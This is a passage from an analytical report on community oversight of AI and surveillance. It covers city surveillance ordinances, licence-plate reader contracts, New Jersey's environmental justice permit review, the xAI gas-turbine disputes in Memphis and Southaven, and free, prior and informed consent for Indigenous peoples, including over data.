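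These laws cover surveillance, so they apply to cameras with image-recognition software but not to a program that scores benefit claims. A council may also overlook AI that a software update adds to technology it has already approved.

Seattle passed its ordinance in 2017 and included technology that the city already owned. Most reviews of that technology ended in approval, often with a request for more reporting, which is not surprising when the police have been using the equipment for years. Reviews of new purchases have had fairly similar results. In October 2024 the council approved police cameras and the software for a real-time crime centre, against the advice of the community working group that reviews such proposals.

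Oakland has the strongest law of the cities here. Its Privacy Advisory Commission, set up in January 2016, grew out of protests against the Domain Awareness Center, a planned hub for surveillance feeds from the port and the city. The council may approve a technology only after it has considered the commission's recommendation and found that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that the plan safeguards civil liberties. The department that wants the technology therefore has to justify it. In 2019 the council banned city departments from using facial recognition, and it later banned predictive policing.

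Pandey and Saxena treat Oakland as a partial escape from the trap they describe and credit four features: a power to refuse that existed before any particular proposal, a reviewing body outside the police, the burden of proof on the department, and yearly reports. This is plausible, but one city is limited evidence for it. They also overstate the commission's power, since the council must consider its advice but doesn't have to follow it. In December 2025 the council approved a new contract for licence-plate cameras that the commission had declined to recommend.

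Oakland's bigger problem has been enforcing the law. The commission has nine volunteer members and no full-time staff. In 2021 the campaign group Secure Justice went to court, arguing that the police and the City Attorney's office had failed to hand over documents the commission had requested. Without access to documents, a commission can only comment, whatever powers the ordinance gives it. One or two paid staff with a right to see the records would probably help more than a stricter legal test.

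A council can weaken an ordinance once it becomes inconvenient, as San Diego's did. The city had installed thousands of "smart" streetlights, and residents learned only later that they contained cameras whose footage the police could use. The outcry led to a 2022 ordinance and a Privacy Advisory Board. In 2023 the board opposed a police plan for 500 streetlight cameras with plate readers, but the council approved it. In early 2024 the council narrowed the list of technologies that need review and gave departments more time. The ordinance had covered several hundred items, many of them dull, so a shorter list might have been sensible from the start. But the council shortened it after departments complained about the workload, which is a poor time to decide what the public no longer needs to see.

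Detroit's police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input or a council vote, and the council extended it in September 2020 despite organised opposition. Tawana Petty, one of the organisers, told the council that majority-Black Detroit was using the technology on its residents while predominantly white cities were banning it. A councillor explained his vote by referring to what victims of crime want, which is a legitimate consideration but doesn't answer her point. The ordinance that followed in 2021 requires a hearing and a vote for new surveillance technology, but it has been weakened from the start by an exception for "exigent circumstances". The police decide what those are, and the council approves the exception in closed session.

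### Plate readers and the renewal date

Licence-plate readers photograph passing cars and log where and when each one went by, so everyone who drives past is a bystander. During 2025, reports spread that outside agencies had searched data from local police cameras to help with federal immigration enforcement, and several cities dropped their contracts, many of them with Flock Safety, the largest supplier. Austin, Texas, let its programme lapse in the summer of 2025. Evanston, Illinois, cancelled in August, as did Cambridge, Massachusetts, in December and Santa Cruz, California, in January 2026.

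New information about who was searching the data seems to have mattered more to these cancellations than surveillance ordinances or the earlier hearings. Evanston had no ordinance like Oakland's, and Cambridge's council had approved the cameras under its ordinance before changing course. Residents could act on the new information because a city can end a contract or decline to renew it. This gives them a way to reopen an approval even where nobody designed one, and it works best when they know the renewal date several months ahead.

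Denver's council unanimously rejected an extension of the city's plate-reader contract in May 2025. The mayor then kept the cameras running on terms that did not need the council's vote. Oakland's ordinance would have made that harder, because it requires the council to approve the technology itself, whatever the contract is worth.

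## Running an environmental justice review

Councils can vote on the cameras a city buys, but private companies own most of the buildings and machinery behind AI. A data centre's neighbours can usually take part when the owner needs a permit, for instance to burn gas or diesel on site. New Jersey has one of the strictest environmental justice reviews in the United States for permits. Its law dates from September 2020, and its Department of Environmental Protection (NJDEP) has applied detailed rules under it since April 2023.

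### New Jersey's procedure

NJDEP's *Environmental Justice Law & Regulations* (2025) describes the review roughly as follows.

1. Screen the area. The review applies in an "overburdened community", a census block group (usually 600 to 3,000 residents) that meets any one of three tests. At least 35% of households have low incomes, or at least 40% of residents identify as minority or belong to a state-recognised tribe, or at least 40% of households have limited English.
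2. Screen the project. The law covers eight kinds of facility, including landfills, scrap yards and major sources of air pollution. It applies when the owner wants a permit for a new facility or an expansion, or wants to renew a major air permit.
3. Measure existing burdens. An online map shows 26 "stressors" for each block group. They include air pollution, lorry traffic and contaminated sites, but also unemployment, flooding and a lack of trees.
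4. Estimate what the project adds. The applicant writes an impact statement, which covers the stressors the facility would bring, the ones it cannot avoid and the measures that would reduce the rest.
5. Hold a hearing. The applicant gives 60 days' notice in a newspaper, on a sign at the site and to property owners within 200 feet. It holds the hearing in the community, takes comments for at least 60 days and answers all of them in writing.
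6. Decide. NJDEP reviews the whole record and then refuses the permit, sets conditions or lets the project proceed. The statute, as reproduced in Justia's *2023 New Jersey Revised Statutes* (2023), forbids a decision until at least 45 days after the hearing.

Steps 3 and 4 both depend on the number of adverse stressors. NJDEP counts a stressor as adverse if it is worse in the block group than the median for places that are not overburdened, using the county or state median, whichever is more protective. Suppose a block group has 18 adverse stressors and the comparison figure is 13. Because the block group already exceeds that figure, a facility that worsens even one of the 18 has a "disproportionate impact". If the block group had only 12, the facility would have a disproportionate impact only if it raised the total above 13.

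Anyone with the map can check this sum, which is an advantage over a consultant's judgement. But it gives a shortage of trees the same weight as fine soot in the air. The three tests in step 1 are also strict cutoffs, so a block group where 34% of households are poor and 39% of residents are minorities gets no review, however many sources of pollution surround it.

The hearing is better than most, since 60 days is enough time to find an engineer and the applicant has to give a reasoned reply. All other permit deadlines stop until the process ends, which gives the applicant a reason to settle objections early. The main weakness is that the applicant runs the hearing and writes the replies. Tenants also get no letter and have to notice the sign, as with zoning hearings in Massachusetts.

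At the end of the review, NJDEP must refuse a new facility that would add to burdens already higher than elsewhere, unless the facility serves a compelling public interest, as Antzoulis (2026) explains in *New Jersey Supreme Court to Review NJDEP's Environmental Justice Rules*. The rules define a compelling public interest as an essential health, safety or environmental need of the community itself, and they exclude economic benefits such as jobs. For an expansion or a renewal, NJDEP can only set conditions.

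A state appeals court upheld the rules in January 2026, and the New Jersey Supreme Court agreed in July to review four parts of them. One is whether an environmental justice review covers a site in a block group that has no residents but borders an overburdened one. This matters for data centres because developers often build them on industrial land where nobody lives. Another is whether NJDEP may treat a long-running facility as new because it lacked a required approval. The rules remain in force during the appeal.

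Data centres are not listed among the eight kinds of facility the law covers, so a data centre comes under it only if its generators or turbines make it a major source of air pollution. In New Jersey, 25 tons of nitrogen oxides a year is enough. The law would probably not cover a data centre that draws all its power from the grid and rarely runs its backup generators, however much noise it makes or water it uses.

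### A duty to study and a power to refuse

Under the older federal model, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, a federal agency must write an environmental impact statement before it takes, funds or approves a major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement covers the likely effects and the alternatives. The act has no equivalent of New Jersey's refusal, so the agency may then approve the project however bad the findings are. The U.S. Supreme Court said in 1989 that the act prohibits "uninformed", rather than "unwise", decisions.

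President Clinton's Executive Order 12898 of 1994 directed agencies to identify and address, "as appropriate", disproportionately high harm to minority and low-income populations. The order explicitly gave nobody a right to sue, but many agencies put an environmental justice chapter in their impact statements, and opponents could challenge a careless chapter in court as a flaw in the study.

Most of this federal structure has weakened. President Trump revoked the order on 21 January 2025, and the White House then withdrew the government-wide regulations that required agencies to invite comments on a draft impact statement and respond to them. The act still requires agencies to invite comments when they announce a full statement.

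In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, about an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. The federal rail board had produced an environmental impact statement of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court overturned the approval because the board had not looked closely enough at the extra drilling and Gulf Coast refining the railway would lead to. The Supreme Court reversed this without dissent, holding that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects and that courts should defer substantially to its choices about what to include. The board could therefore leave out the effects on people near the refineries. By the same reasoning, an agency that approves a pipeline to a data centre could argue that it need not study the exhaust from the data centre's turbines.

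On 3 December 2026 President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which aims to speed up approvals for renewable and fossil fuel projects. *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the bill set unions and the clean energy industry against environmental and tribal groups. Treisman (2026), in *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk*, reports that it weakens several foundational environmental and historic preservation laws. The campaign group New Jersey LCV (2026) wants fewer obstacles to clean energy but objects that the act sidelines local communities and Indigenous peoples. Agencies have not yet had time to apply the act.

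State laws are therefore now the main place to look for a review with consequences. California, Connecticut, Minnesota and Massachusetts have passed laws similar to New Jersey's or require similar analysis, according to Inside Climate News' *The Fight Over New Jersey's Tough Environmental Justice Law*, and some people think New York's 2023 law may prove tougher. An organiser should check whether the state's law includes a power to refuse, because several mainly require a study.

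### Whether the reviews changed decisions

Civil rights complaints have the weakest record. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids recipients of federal money, including state permit offices, to discriminate by race, colour or national origin. Since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling, individuals cannot sue under Title VI over policies that are discriminatory only in effect, so they usually complain to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 2015 the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, reviewed 265 complaints from 1996 to 2013 and found that the EPA had rejected or dismissed more than nine in ten. Some of these were late or named a body outside the EPA's authority, so the figure doesn't measure how many valid complaints the EPA turned away.

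The EPA could also be very slow. It took until January 2017 to decide a 1992 complaint about a power station near Flint. It found that Michigan officials had discriminated against Black residents in the public hearings, but by then the plant had been running for about twenty years. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases about discriminatory effects, so a new complaint is unlikely to be resolved faster.

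Comments on federal rules have a somewhat better record. The political scientist Devin Judge-Lord compared proposed rules with final ones and found that agencies were more likely to address environmental justice when commenters had raised it, though some agencies responded much more than others. This is decent evidence that agencies read comments. But the study measures what agencies wrote, so an agency would count as responsive if it added a paragraph concluding that a rule has no unequal effects. Commenters may also raise the issue mostly where the agency was already going to discuss it.

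*Friends of Buckingham v. State Air Pollution Control Board* (2020) is the clearest success for residents. Virginia's air board had approved a gas compressor station for the Atlantic Coast Pipeline in Union Hill, a community founded by freed slaves after the Civil War. Figures for larger census areas had obscured who lived there. Residents and an anthropologist went door to door and found that 83% of the people they counted were not white. State law required the board to consider whether the site suited the activity. The federal appeals court wrote that environmental justice is "not merely a box to be checked". It threw out the permit because the board had never determined who lived nearby or whether the station would harm them disproportionately.

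The companies abandoned the pipeline six months later, blaming costs and legal uncertainty. Other lawsuits contributed to that uncertainty, so the outcome was not due to Union Hill alone. But the residents' survey was probably their most useful evidence, and other groups could copy it at little expense. Any group near a planned data centre should consider doing its own count before it accepts the official map.

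New Jersey's power to refuse has a short and mixed history. NJDEP issued its first decision under the rules on 5 June 2025, more than two years after they took effect. It allowed the Linden Recycle Center to expand, on condition that the company develop an anti-idling programme, evaluate its vehicle fleet and carry out a community engagement plan (NJDEP, *Environmental Justice Newsletter*, 2025). NJDEP could not have refused this application because it was for an expansion.

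The harder case was a backup power plant for a sewage works in Newark's Ironbound district, which already has three power plants. The sewage works lost power during Superstorm Sandy in 2012 and spilled hundreds of millions of gallons of raw sewage. "When there's a power outage, we don't stop flushing our toilets," the state's environment commissioner said in ABC News' *New Jersey to allow power plant hotly fought by Newark residents*. NJDEP handled the case under an interim order that preceded the rules, and permitted the $180 million plant for emergencies only. This was a reasonable use of an exception for essential needs, but residents had some reason to doubt that a fourth plant was the only way to meet the need.

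The Ironbound Community Corporation, a local group, challenged the permit and joined the city in suing the sewerage commission. By early 2026 two judges had ordered a halt to construction while the cases continued. So far the courts have done more than the review to delay that plant. The law may still deter companies from proposing plants they expect NJDEP to refuse, an effect that its decisions would not show. New Jersey's main business association complains of "a chilling effect", which is consistent with deterrence, though a trade group has good reason to exaggerate it.

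### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened its Colossus data centre in 2024 in a former appliance factory in southwest Memphis. It is close to Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood with a long history of industrial pollution. The company could not get enough electricity from the grid quickly, so it brought in gas turbines on trailers. The county health department took the view that temporary turbines needed no permit for their first 364 days. There was therefore no application to comment on and no hearing, although the turbines were running.

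xAI applied in January 2025 for a permit for 15 turbines. That spring the Southern Environmental Law Center, a group of public interest lawyers, published aerial photographs showing 35. Residents packed a hearing in April, most of them to object, and in June the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, gave notice that it intended to sue. The county issued the permit on 2 July. It limits the 15 turbines to 87 tons of nitrogen oxides and 9.8 tons of formaldehyde a year, requires pollution controls and expires on 2 January 2027.

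These conditions are valuable, but the hearing probably deserves little credit for them. The limits are just below the thresholds at which federal law commonly treats a plant as a major source, which are 100 tons for nitrogen oxides and 10 tons for a single hazardous pollutant such as formaldehyde. A company's consultants would choose such limits even if no residents took part. The photographs and the threat of a lawsuit probably had more effect, because they made it difficult to keep running turbines without a permit.

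New Jersey's rules would have been much harder for the Memphis plant to meet. Boxtown is well above the state's 40% minority threshold, the plant's 87 tons of nitrogen oxides are well over the limit of 25, and the plant was new. The state would have had to refuse a permit unless xAI could avoid adding to the neighbourhood's burdens or show that the plant met an essential need of its residents.

The company then did much the same across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where a power plant supplies its Colossus 2 data centre. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that the state's regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines were exempt because they were mobile, sitting on trailers, and temporary, each staying less than a year. According to the NAACP, xAI had at least 27 turbines there by April 2026, with a capacity of 495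 megawatts, and they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. This is roughly ten times as much per megawatt as the Memphis permit allows. The comparison is between a plaintiff's estimate and a legal limit, but it suggests what residents lose when regulators don't require a permit.

In February 2026, *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) presented images as evidence that xAI was still defying EPA rules in Mississippi. Residents objected at a hearing that month, and in March the state's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines. The NAACP sued in April over the turbines xAI had installed without permits, seeking pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

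The Clean Air Act lets citizens sue polluters directly, but the federal government has tried to stop the NAACP's air permit suit against xAI. The Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it over the NAACP's objection (Law360, *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed*). Judge Debra Brown refused the request on 19 October. The department also filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it can end the suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

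On 30 October Judge Brown rejected xAI's own request to dismiss. She ruled that the turbines are not "mobile sources", that the regulator's opinion did not bind the court, and that citizen lawsuits under the act are constitutional. She has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), the company has also asked a federal appeals court to pause the case, arguing that the military relies on Grok, its AI model, for targeting. Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises* covers a separate proposed class action brought by neighbours over noise.

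A review attached to a permit doesn't happen if the regulator decides that no permit is needed. Residents who see equipment arrive should immediately ask the regulator, in writing, which permit covers it. If the regulator replies in writing that none does, a lawyer at least has something to challenge. The Southaven ruling should make that challenge easier, although it came more than a year after the first turbines arrived.

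### Votes that stopped data centres

Local councils have refused data centres far more often than environmental regulators have. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks opposition to data centres, found that local resistance blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. These totals use the project values that developers announced, and delayed projects may well go ahead.

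Three cases from 2025 show how differently a refusal can turn out. In Chandler, Arizona, the council stopped an AI data centre in December by voting 7–0 against rezoning the land, despite lobbying by a former US senator. In Indianapolis, Google withdrew a proposal in September just before the council was due to vote on it. Tucson's council voted unanimously in August against annexing the site of a large project, after residents objected to its demand for water and power. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city, and went ahead with the project, but changed to a cooling system that uses much less water.

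In September, the board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a data centre. The developer sued, arguing that the small township was unlawfully excluding a legitimate land use, and it settled within weeks. The data centre went ahead, and the township got about $14 million for purposes such as fire services and farmland preservation. A council that wants its refusal to hold should therefore write down reasons tied to its own zoning code, and should also budget for lawyers.

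A zoning vote is quicker than an environmental justice review and needs no threshold or stressor count. But a council decides only whether it wants the project on its own land. If Chandler refuses, nobody has to check whether the developer's next choice is a poorer place with more pollution and less legal help. The people who speak at the hearing may also be as unrepresentative as those in the Boston housing study. Boxtown had no rezoning vote because xAI moved into an existing factory. Councils can close that gap by requiring a special permit for any data centre above a certain size, even in an existing industrial building.

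Zoning boards are also the wrong place for some objections. Fears about electricity bills should go to the utility commission, and a project on Indigenous land raises the separate question of whether that people consents.

### When the harm has no map

The approach described so far depends on pollution staying near its source. In *Algorithms as Social-Ecological-Technological Systems*, Rakova and Dobbe (2023) propose extending the approach to algorithms in general. They argue that an algorithm cannot be separated from the society and natural environment around it, so an audit of only data and code will miss much of the harm. Their grid of questions for auditors includes whether the system affects people's access to water, food and energy, whose knowledge counts, and what power the communities involved have to shape the audit.

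They also make three recommendations. Audits should include a wider range of people and evidence, and present open options instead of a single verdict. People harmed by a system should have a way to report it, contest it and get redress. Evaluation should be tied to a place, with local communities developing their own tools for it.

The first two recommendations would improve almost any audit. The analogy fits the third less well, and the New Jersey steps can help test it. They need little change for software that directs police patrols, because the police know which streets it sends officers to. A city could count stops in each block group, compare the total with the rest of the city and require a hearing before adding more. The steps are harder to apply to software that scores families for a welfare office, because the families are scattered. But the agency holds their records, so it could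 compare burdens by income or race instead of by street.

Step 1 fails for a program that screens CVs for hundreds of employers, because the people it rejects live everywhere and do not know one another. A list of affected groups could replace the map, but there would still be no permit application for a hearing to consider. The missing permit is probably the bigger problem. A regulator that had to license CV-screening software could find ways to consult job seekers, but even a perfect map of the harm would be little use if no public body had a decision to make.

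Cumulative burden seems to be the most transferable idea from environmental justice, and the grid touches on it only indirectly. One agency may score a family's risk of child maltreatment, another may check the family for benefit fraud, and the police may use software that sends more patrols down its street. Canada's questionnaire and the EU's rights assessment examine one system at a time, so each system could pass as a moderate risk. A count modelled on the 26 stressors would add up the three systems before anybody approved a fourth. It would have the same fault as New Jersey's count, since somebody would have to decide whether a fraud check weighs as much as a police stop.

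Rakova and Dobbe do not report testing their questions on a working system, and they leave the link to existing policy for future work. They quote the view that "justice must include self-governing authority", but none of their three recommendations gives a community the power to refuse a system. An agency could complete the whole grid and then deploy the system unchanged, so their proposal is closer to the federal duty to study than to New Jersey's law.

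## Seeking a community's consent

In New Jersey, the state's environment department has the power to refuse a polluting plant, rather than the plant's neighbours. Indigenous peoples have a claim to make that kind of decision themselves, under the standard of free, prior and informed consent (FPIC). Governments endorse the standard far more readily than they apply it, and lawyers still dispute whether a people's refusal can stop a project.

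### The four words

"Free" means that nobody threatens, bribes or misleads people into agreeing. The Kichwa people of Sarayaku, in the Ecuadorian Amazon, had no such freedom. In 1996 Ecuador granted an oil concession covering much of their land without asking them. The oil company offered money and medical care in return for support. Its crews, protected by the army, later buried more than a tonne of explosives in the forest for seismic surveys.

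"Prior" means before the government approves anything, and ideally before the developer has spent so much that it can't afford a refusal. Until 2025, a prospector could register a mineral claim in British Columbia online with no consultation beforehand, and the First Nation whose territory it was might learn of the claim only afterwards.

"Informed" means people know, in a language they use, how large the project is, how long it will last, its risks and its likely profits. For a data centre, this would include where the water and power will come from and how large the site could grow. For a speech model trained on recordings of a people, it would include who may copy the recordings.

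"Consent" is a collective decision that a people makes through its own institutions, and it can be a refusal or come with conditions.

### Agreement, or an honest attempt at it

The main binding treaty is Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, adopted in 1989. Only 24 countries have ratified it, 14 of them in Latin America. Article 6 requires governments to consult Indigenous peoples in good faith and seek their agreement or consent. A government that honestly tries but fails to get agreement may generally go ahead. The convention is stricter about moving people off their land, but even then a government that cannot get consent may proceed through a legal procedure such as a public inquiry.

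The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, has stronger wording but is not a treaty. Article 19 covers laws and administrative measures, and Article 32 covers projects on Indigenous land. Under both, states are to consult and cooperate in good faith "in order to obtain" consent.

Most governments read those words as a duty to try to obtain consent, and this reading has some support. Negotiators replaced an earlier draft that would have let Indigenous peoples require states to obtain their consent to projects. The drafters also evidently knew how to write a flat prohibition, since Article 10 rules out relocation without consent and Article 29 does the same for storing hazardous materials on Indigenous land.

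The usual reply is that people who cannot refuse have not consented. A practical argument seems stronger. If a government may proceed after enough meetings, it and the developer only have to sit through them, and neither has much reason to change the project. This is a good argument about what the rule should be, but it doesn't settle what states agreed to in 2007.

In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled on logging and mining concessions that Suriname had granted on the Saramaka people's land. The court required three safeguards for such projects: effective consultation, a reasonable share of the benefits, and a prior independent assessment of environmental and social effects. For large-scale projects with a major impact on the territory, the state must also obtain the people's consent. A small logging permit would therefore need consultation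 but not consent, while a dam that flooded half the territory would need both. But the government usually makes the first judgement about which kind of project it is dealing with.

In its 2012 ruling on Sarayaku, the same court held that the state must do the consulting itself rather than leave it to the company, and must start early, follow the people's customs and aim for agreement. It did not hold that Ecuador needed the Kichwa's consent. Ecuador, which had accepted responsibility, had to pay compensation, deal with the explosives and consult properly before any future project.

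### Canada's duty to consult

Canada's version comes from its constitution and from the Supreme Court of Canada's *Haida Nation v. British Columbia (Minister of Forests)* (2004). British Columbia had allowed a forestry company to take over a licence to log Haida Gwaii, islands that the Haida claimed but had not yet proved in court were theirs. Such cases take many years, so the Haida might have won the land only after the old trees had been cut down. The court held that the duty to consult and accommodate can arise before a claim is decided (Hartley, 2005, *Upholding the Honour of the Crown*). The duty begins when the government knows, or ought to know, of a possible Indigenous right and is considering something that might harm it.

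The amount of consultation required depends on the strength of the claim and the seriousness of the harm. If the claim is weak and the harm minor, the government may only have to give notice, share information and discuss any concerns. If the claim is strong and the harm serious, the people may be entitled to make submissions, take a formal part in the decision and receive written reasons. Accommodation means changing the plan to reduce the harm. The court said that a people has no veto while its claim is unproven, and that only the government owes the duty, not the forestry company. Once a people has proved its title, a 2014 ruling requires the government to get its consent or justify overriding it.

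British Columbia passed a law to implement the UN Declaration in 2019, and Canada's Parliament did the same in 2021. Courts have since disagreed about how much those laws changed. The main federal case concerns a nuclear waste landfill at Chalk River, Ontario, which the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission approved in 2024. Kebaowek First Nation, which regards the site as part of its traditional territory, challenged the approval, and in February 2025 the Federal Court overturned it because the commission had not considered the Declaration. The judge did not give Kebaowek the power to refuse the landfill (Fasken, *The Federal Court Finds that FPIC is Not a Veto*, 2025), but OKT Law (2025) read the ruling as requiring robust, deep consultation that takes account of a people's own laws.

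The Federal Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in October 2026. It held that the 2021 act sets up a process for implementing the Declaration and does not put its articles into immediate effect, so the commission had been right to apply the ordinary duty to consult (Mach, 2026, *UNDRIP does not automatically prevail when inconsistent with Canadian law*). One of Kebaowek's lawyers pointed out that the commission can still choose to consider the Declaration. The nation has since turned to the Supreme Court, according to the weekly bulletin of First Peoples Law (2026).

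This result is discouraging for anyone who relies on the Declaration, because hazardous waste is one of the few subjects it addresses bluntly. Kebaowek did better with an ordinary environmental law. *Court rejects CNL's appeal of previous species-at-risk ruling* (Kuijper Dickson, 2026) reports that in June the same appeal court sided with the nation and three environmental groups over the same landfill's threat to species at risk.

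British Columbia's highest court went further than the federal one. In December 2025 it declared, by two votes to one, that the province's system for mineral claims was inconsistent with Article 32 (Fasken, *UNDRIP in Action*, 2025). *B.C. Court of Appeal finds mineral tenure regime inconsistent with UNDRIP*, a commentary by another law firm, McCarthy Tétrault, warned that the ruling might give opponents a new basis for challenging provincial approvals.

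The ruling may not last, because the province's new government plans to repeal the 2019 law it rests on. *B.C. seeks pause in Supreme Court case* (Joveski, 2026) reports that on 2 December the attorney general asked the Supreme Court of Canada to put off the province's appeal until after the spring 2027 legislative session, because repeal would make most of it moot. The duty to consult would survive repeal because it comes from the constitution. A people choosing between legal arguments should probably put the constitutional one first, even though it offers less.

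British Columbia's 2019 law lets the province and an Indigenous government agree in advance that a particular decision needs the people's consent. There is at least one recorded case of a First Nation consenting under the law. In January 2026 the province approved the Eskay Creek mine, its first consent-based decision with a First Nation according to *Amidst DRIPA Criticism, BC Claims a Win for Collaborative Decision-Making* (Follett Hosgood, 2026).

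### A consent process, step by step

The process below would suit a mine, a data centre or a collection of voice recordings.

1. Find out who represents the people. The people decides this, and there may be two answers. When a company planned the Coastal GasLink pipeline across British Columbia, elected councils along the route signed agreements with it. Hereditary chiefs of the Wet'suwet'en, whose authority is older than the councils, refused, and the dispute led to rail blockades across Canada in early 2020. An organiser who finds two such bodies should give them time to settle the matter and should not simply deal with the friendlier one.
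2. Ask for the people's own protocol. Some peoples have written rules for outsiders who want their agreement. The Wajãpi of Brazil published theirs in 2014. In 2017 a Brazilian court suspended the licence for a gold mine until the authorities consulted the Juruna people in the way that the Juruna's protocol sets out. If there is no protocol, the developer can pay for the people to write one before anybody discusses the project.
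3. Pay for independent advice. The people chooses its own lawyer, engineer and translator, and the developer pays for them. The money should be due whatever the answer turns out to be, and it is best to put it in an account that the developer doesn't control.
4. Allow enough time. The people's calendar of assemblies should set the pace. The 60 days that New Jersey allows would be short for a community that first has to find out what a data centre does.
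5. Record the answer. This can be yes, no or yes with conditions, and the record should state who decided and how. Conditions belong in the permit or a contract, where a court can enforce them. If the answer is no, both sides need a rule about when the developer may ask again, because otherwise it can keep asking until it gets a yes.
6. Return when the project changes. The agreement should list the changes that reopen it. For a data centre, these might be more power, a new source of water or gas turbines on the site. For voice recordings, they might be a new buyer or a new use.

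The list follows general practice and the court rulings above, and no single law requires all of it. Developers can most easily skip the fifth step, since a vague record benefits them. *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), a draft study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which advises the UN Human Rights Council, recommends that companies archive the documents from every consultation about projects on Indigenous land. It also suggests video and audio recording, if both sides agree, so that people can later check whether the company kept its promises.

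### How often consultation ends in approval

In Latin America, where most of the evidence comes from, completed consultations about mining, oil and gas have overwhelmingly ended in approval. No public body seems to keep a regional count, so an exact rate is not available. Approval also doesn't always mean that the community consented. Under Peru's 2011 consultation law, for example, the state makes the final decision if the two sides don't agree, so it can approve a project that the community refused.

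Prior consultation has seldom prevented unsustainable projects on Indigenous land, although *Participation on the Edge*, by Zaremberg and Torres Wong, notes that some environmental groups see it as a way to do so. In a book on the subject, Torres Wong concludes that social mobilisation, not prior consultation, is the most effective way to stop extraction in ecologically fragile Indigenous territories. *The right to decide*, which compares Mexico, Ecuador and Peru, similarly reports that mass protests, lawsuits and blockades shaped decisions there, while the state's control over minerals and oil went unchallenged.

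Two other works try to explain why the consultations achieve so little. *Prior Consultation in Latin American Extractives* argues that the formal rules have "blocked the very participation they were intended to encourage", and traces this to what a state must determine before consulting anyone. *Governance capture and socio-environmental conflict*, which draws on fieldwork in Brazil and Peru, argues that mining interests have captured the system and left some communities with little choice but risky protest.

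Consultations can have a high approval rate without being a sham, since a poor community may sincerely want the jobs or a share of the revenue. The communities most opposed to a project also often boycott the consultation or block the road to it, so their refusal isn't counted. Still, when consultations almost never end in refusal, developers have little reason to offer much in return for approval.

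A recorded approval can be misleading. In *Communities, environmental groups voice concerns about controversial consultation process approval*, Herrera quotes Ecuador's mining chamber, which announced that "100% of the inhabitants" of one Indigenous community had approved a Canadian company's gold project. Other affected communities disputed the process. Herrera works for a campaign group that opposes such mines, but later events support the doubts. Tens of thousands of people marched against the project in the nearby city of Cuenca, and in October 2025 the government revoked its environmental licence.

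Philippine law on consent is much stronger than the law in most of Latin America. Under the Indigenous Peoples' Rights Act of 1997, no agency may issue or renew a licence on ancestral land until a national commission certifies that the people concerned has consented, by consensus under its own customary law. But the commission organises the process and decides whose consent counts. At Mount Canatuan, on the island of Mindanao, a gold mine went ahead in the early 2000s with the approval of a council of elders that traditional leaders of the Subanon people did not recognise. In 2011, after years of mining, the company joined a ritual to acknowledge the wrongs it had done. A legal veto can therefore fail to protect a community when an outside body decides who may consent on its behalf.

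Refusals do sometimes hold. The clearest case is in India, where the mining company Vedanta wanted to mine bauxite in the Niyamgiri hills, which are sacred to the Dongria Kondh people. In 2013 the Supreme Court of India sent the question to the village assemblies, with a judge observing. All twelve voted against the mine, and in January 2014 the environment ministry refused permission. The state of Odisha's mining corporation later tried to reopen the matter, but the court rejected its request in 2016.

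Lawsuits over missing or faulty consultations can also stop a project, though usually less permanently. Vela-Almeida and Torres, in *Consultation in Ecuador*, found that such suits led to fairly favourable rulings and halted several projects, at least temporarily. In 2019, for instance, the Waorani people won a ruling that Ecuador's consultation about selling oil rights on their land was invalid.

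At Niyamgiri, the court had told the government in advance to put the question to the villages, and the villages had been organising against the mine for years, with help from campaigners abroad. The effects of the court's instruction and the organising are difficult to separate. The Latin American evidence suggests that organising matters more, but without a binding vote the government is free to try again after the protests end.

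### Indigenous data

An Indigenous people can also be a bystander to an AI system that operates far from its land. The Expert Mechanism's study defines Indigenous data as information in any form that is "about, from or may affect Indigenous Peoples". This definition is much wider than the European idea of personal data, since people affected by a system would have a claim even if it used none of their records.

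In one of the study's examples, India's programme to digitise land records dispossessed Adivasi communities, the country's Indigenous peoples, because it did not allow for land owned collectively by a community. In another, facial recognition systems in New Zealand supermarkets have misidentified Māori people. Adivasi villages could not opt out of the land register, whereas shoppers can, at least in principle, go elsewhere.

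The study recommends that governments and companies recognise a people's authority over its data, including data that AI systems use, and seek its consent before collecting any. It endorses the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics), a set of standards from an international Indigenous network. Neither the recommendations nor the principles are binding. The definition is also too wide to apply easily as a strict rule, because nearly any national dataset "may affect" Indigenous people.

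Consent to data collection does not determine how the data is used later. According to the study, Colombia had an FPIC process for its 2018 census, but the country's census left Indigenous peoples mistrustful of how other organisations use data about them. Peoples avoid that problem when they run the system themselves. Inuit organisations carry out every stage of Canada's National Inuit Health Survey, and Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, has built its own language software, which other Indigenous radio stations can use. Such systems are still the exception. A Māori organisation told the Expert Mechanism that outsiders control much of the data about Māori, although Māori experts have designed a governance model for the whole public service.

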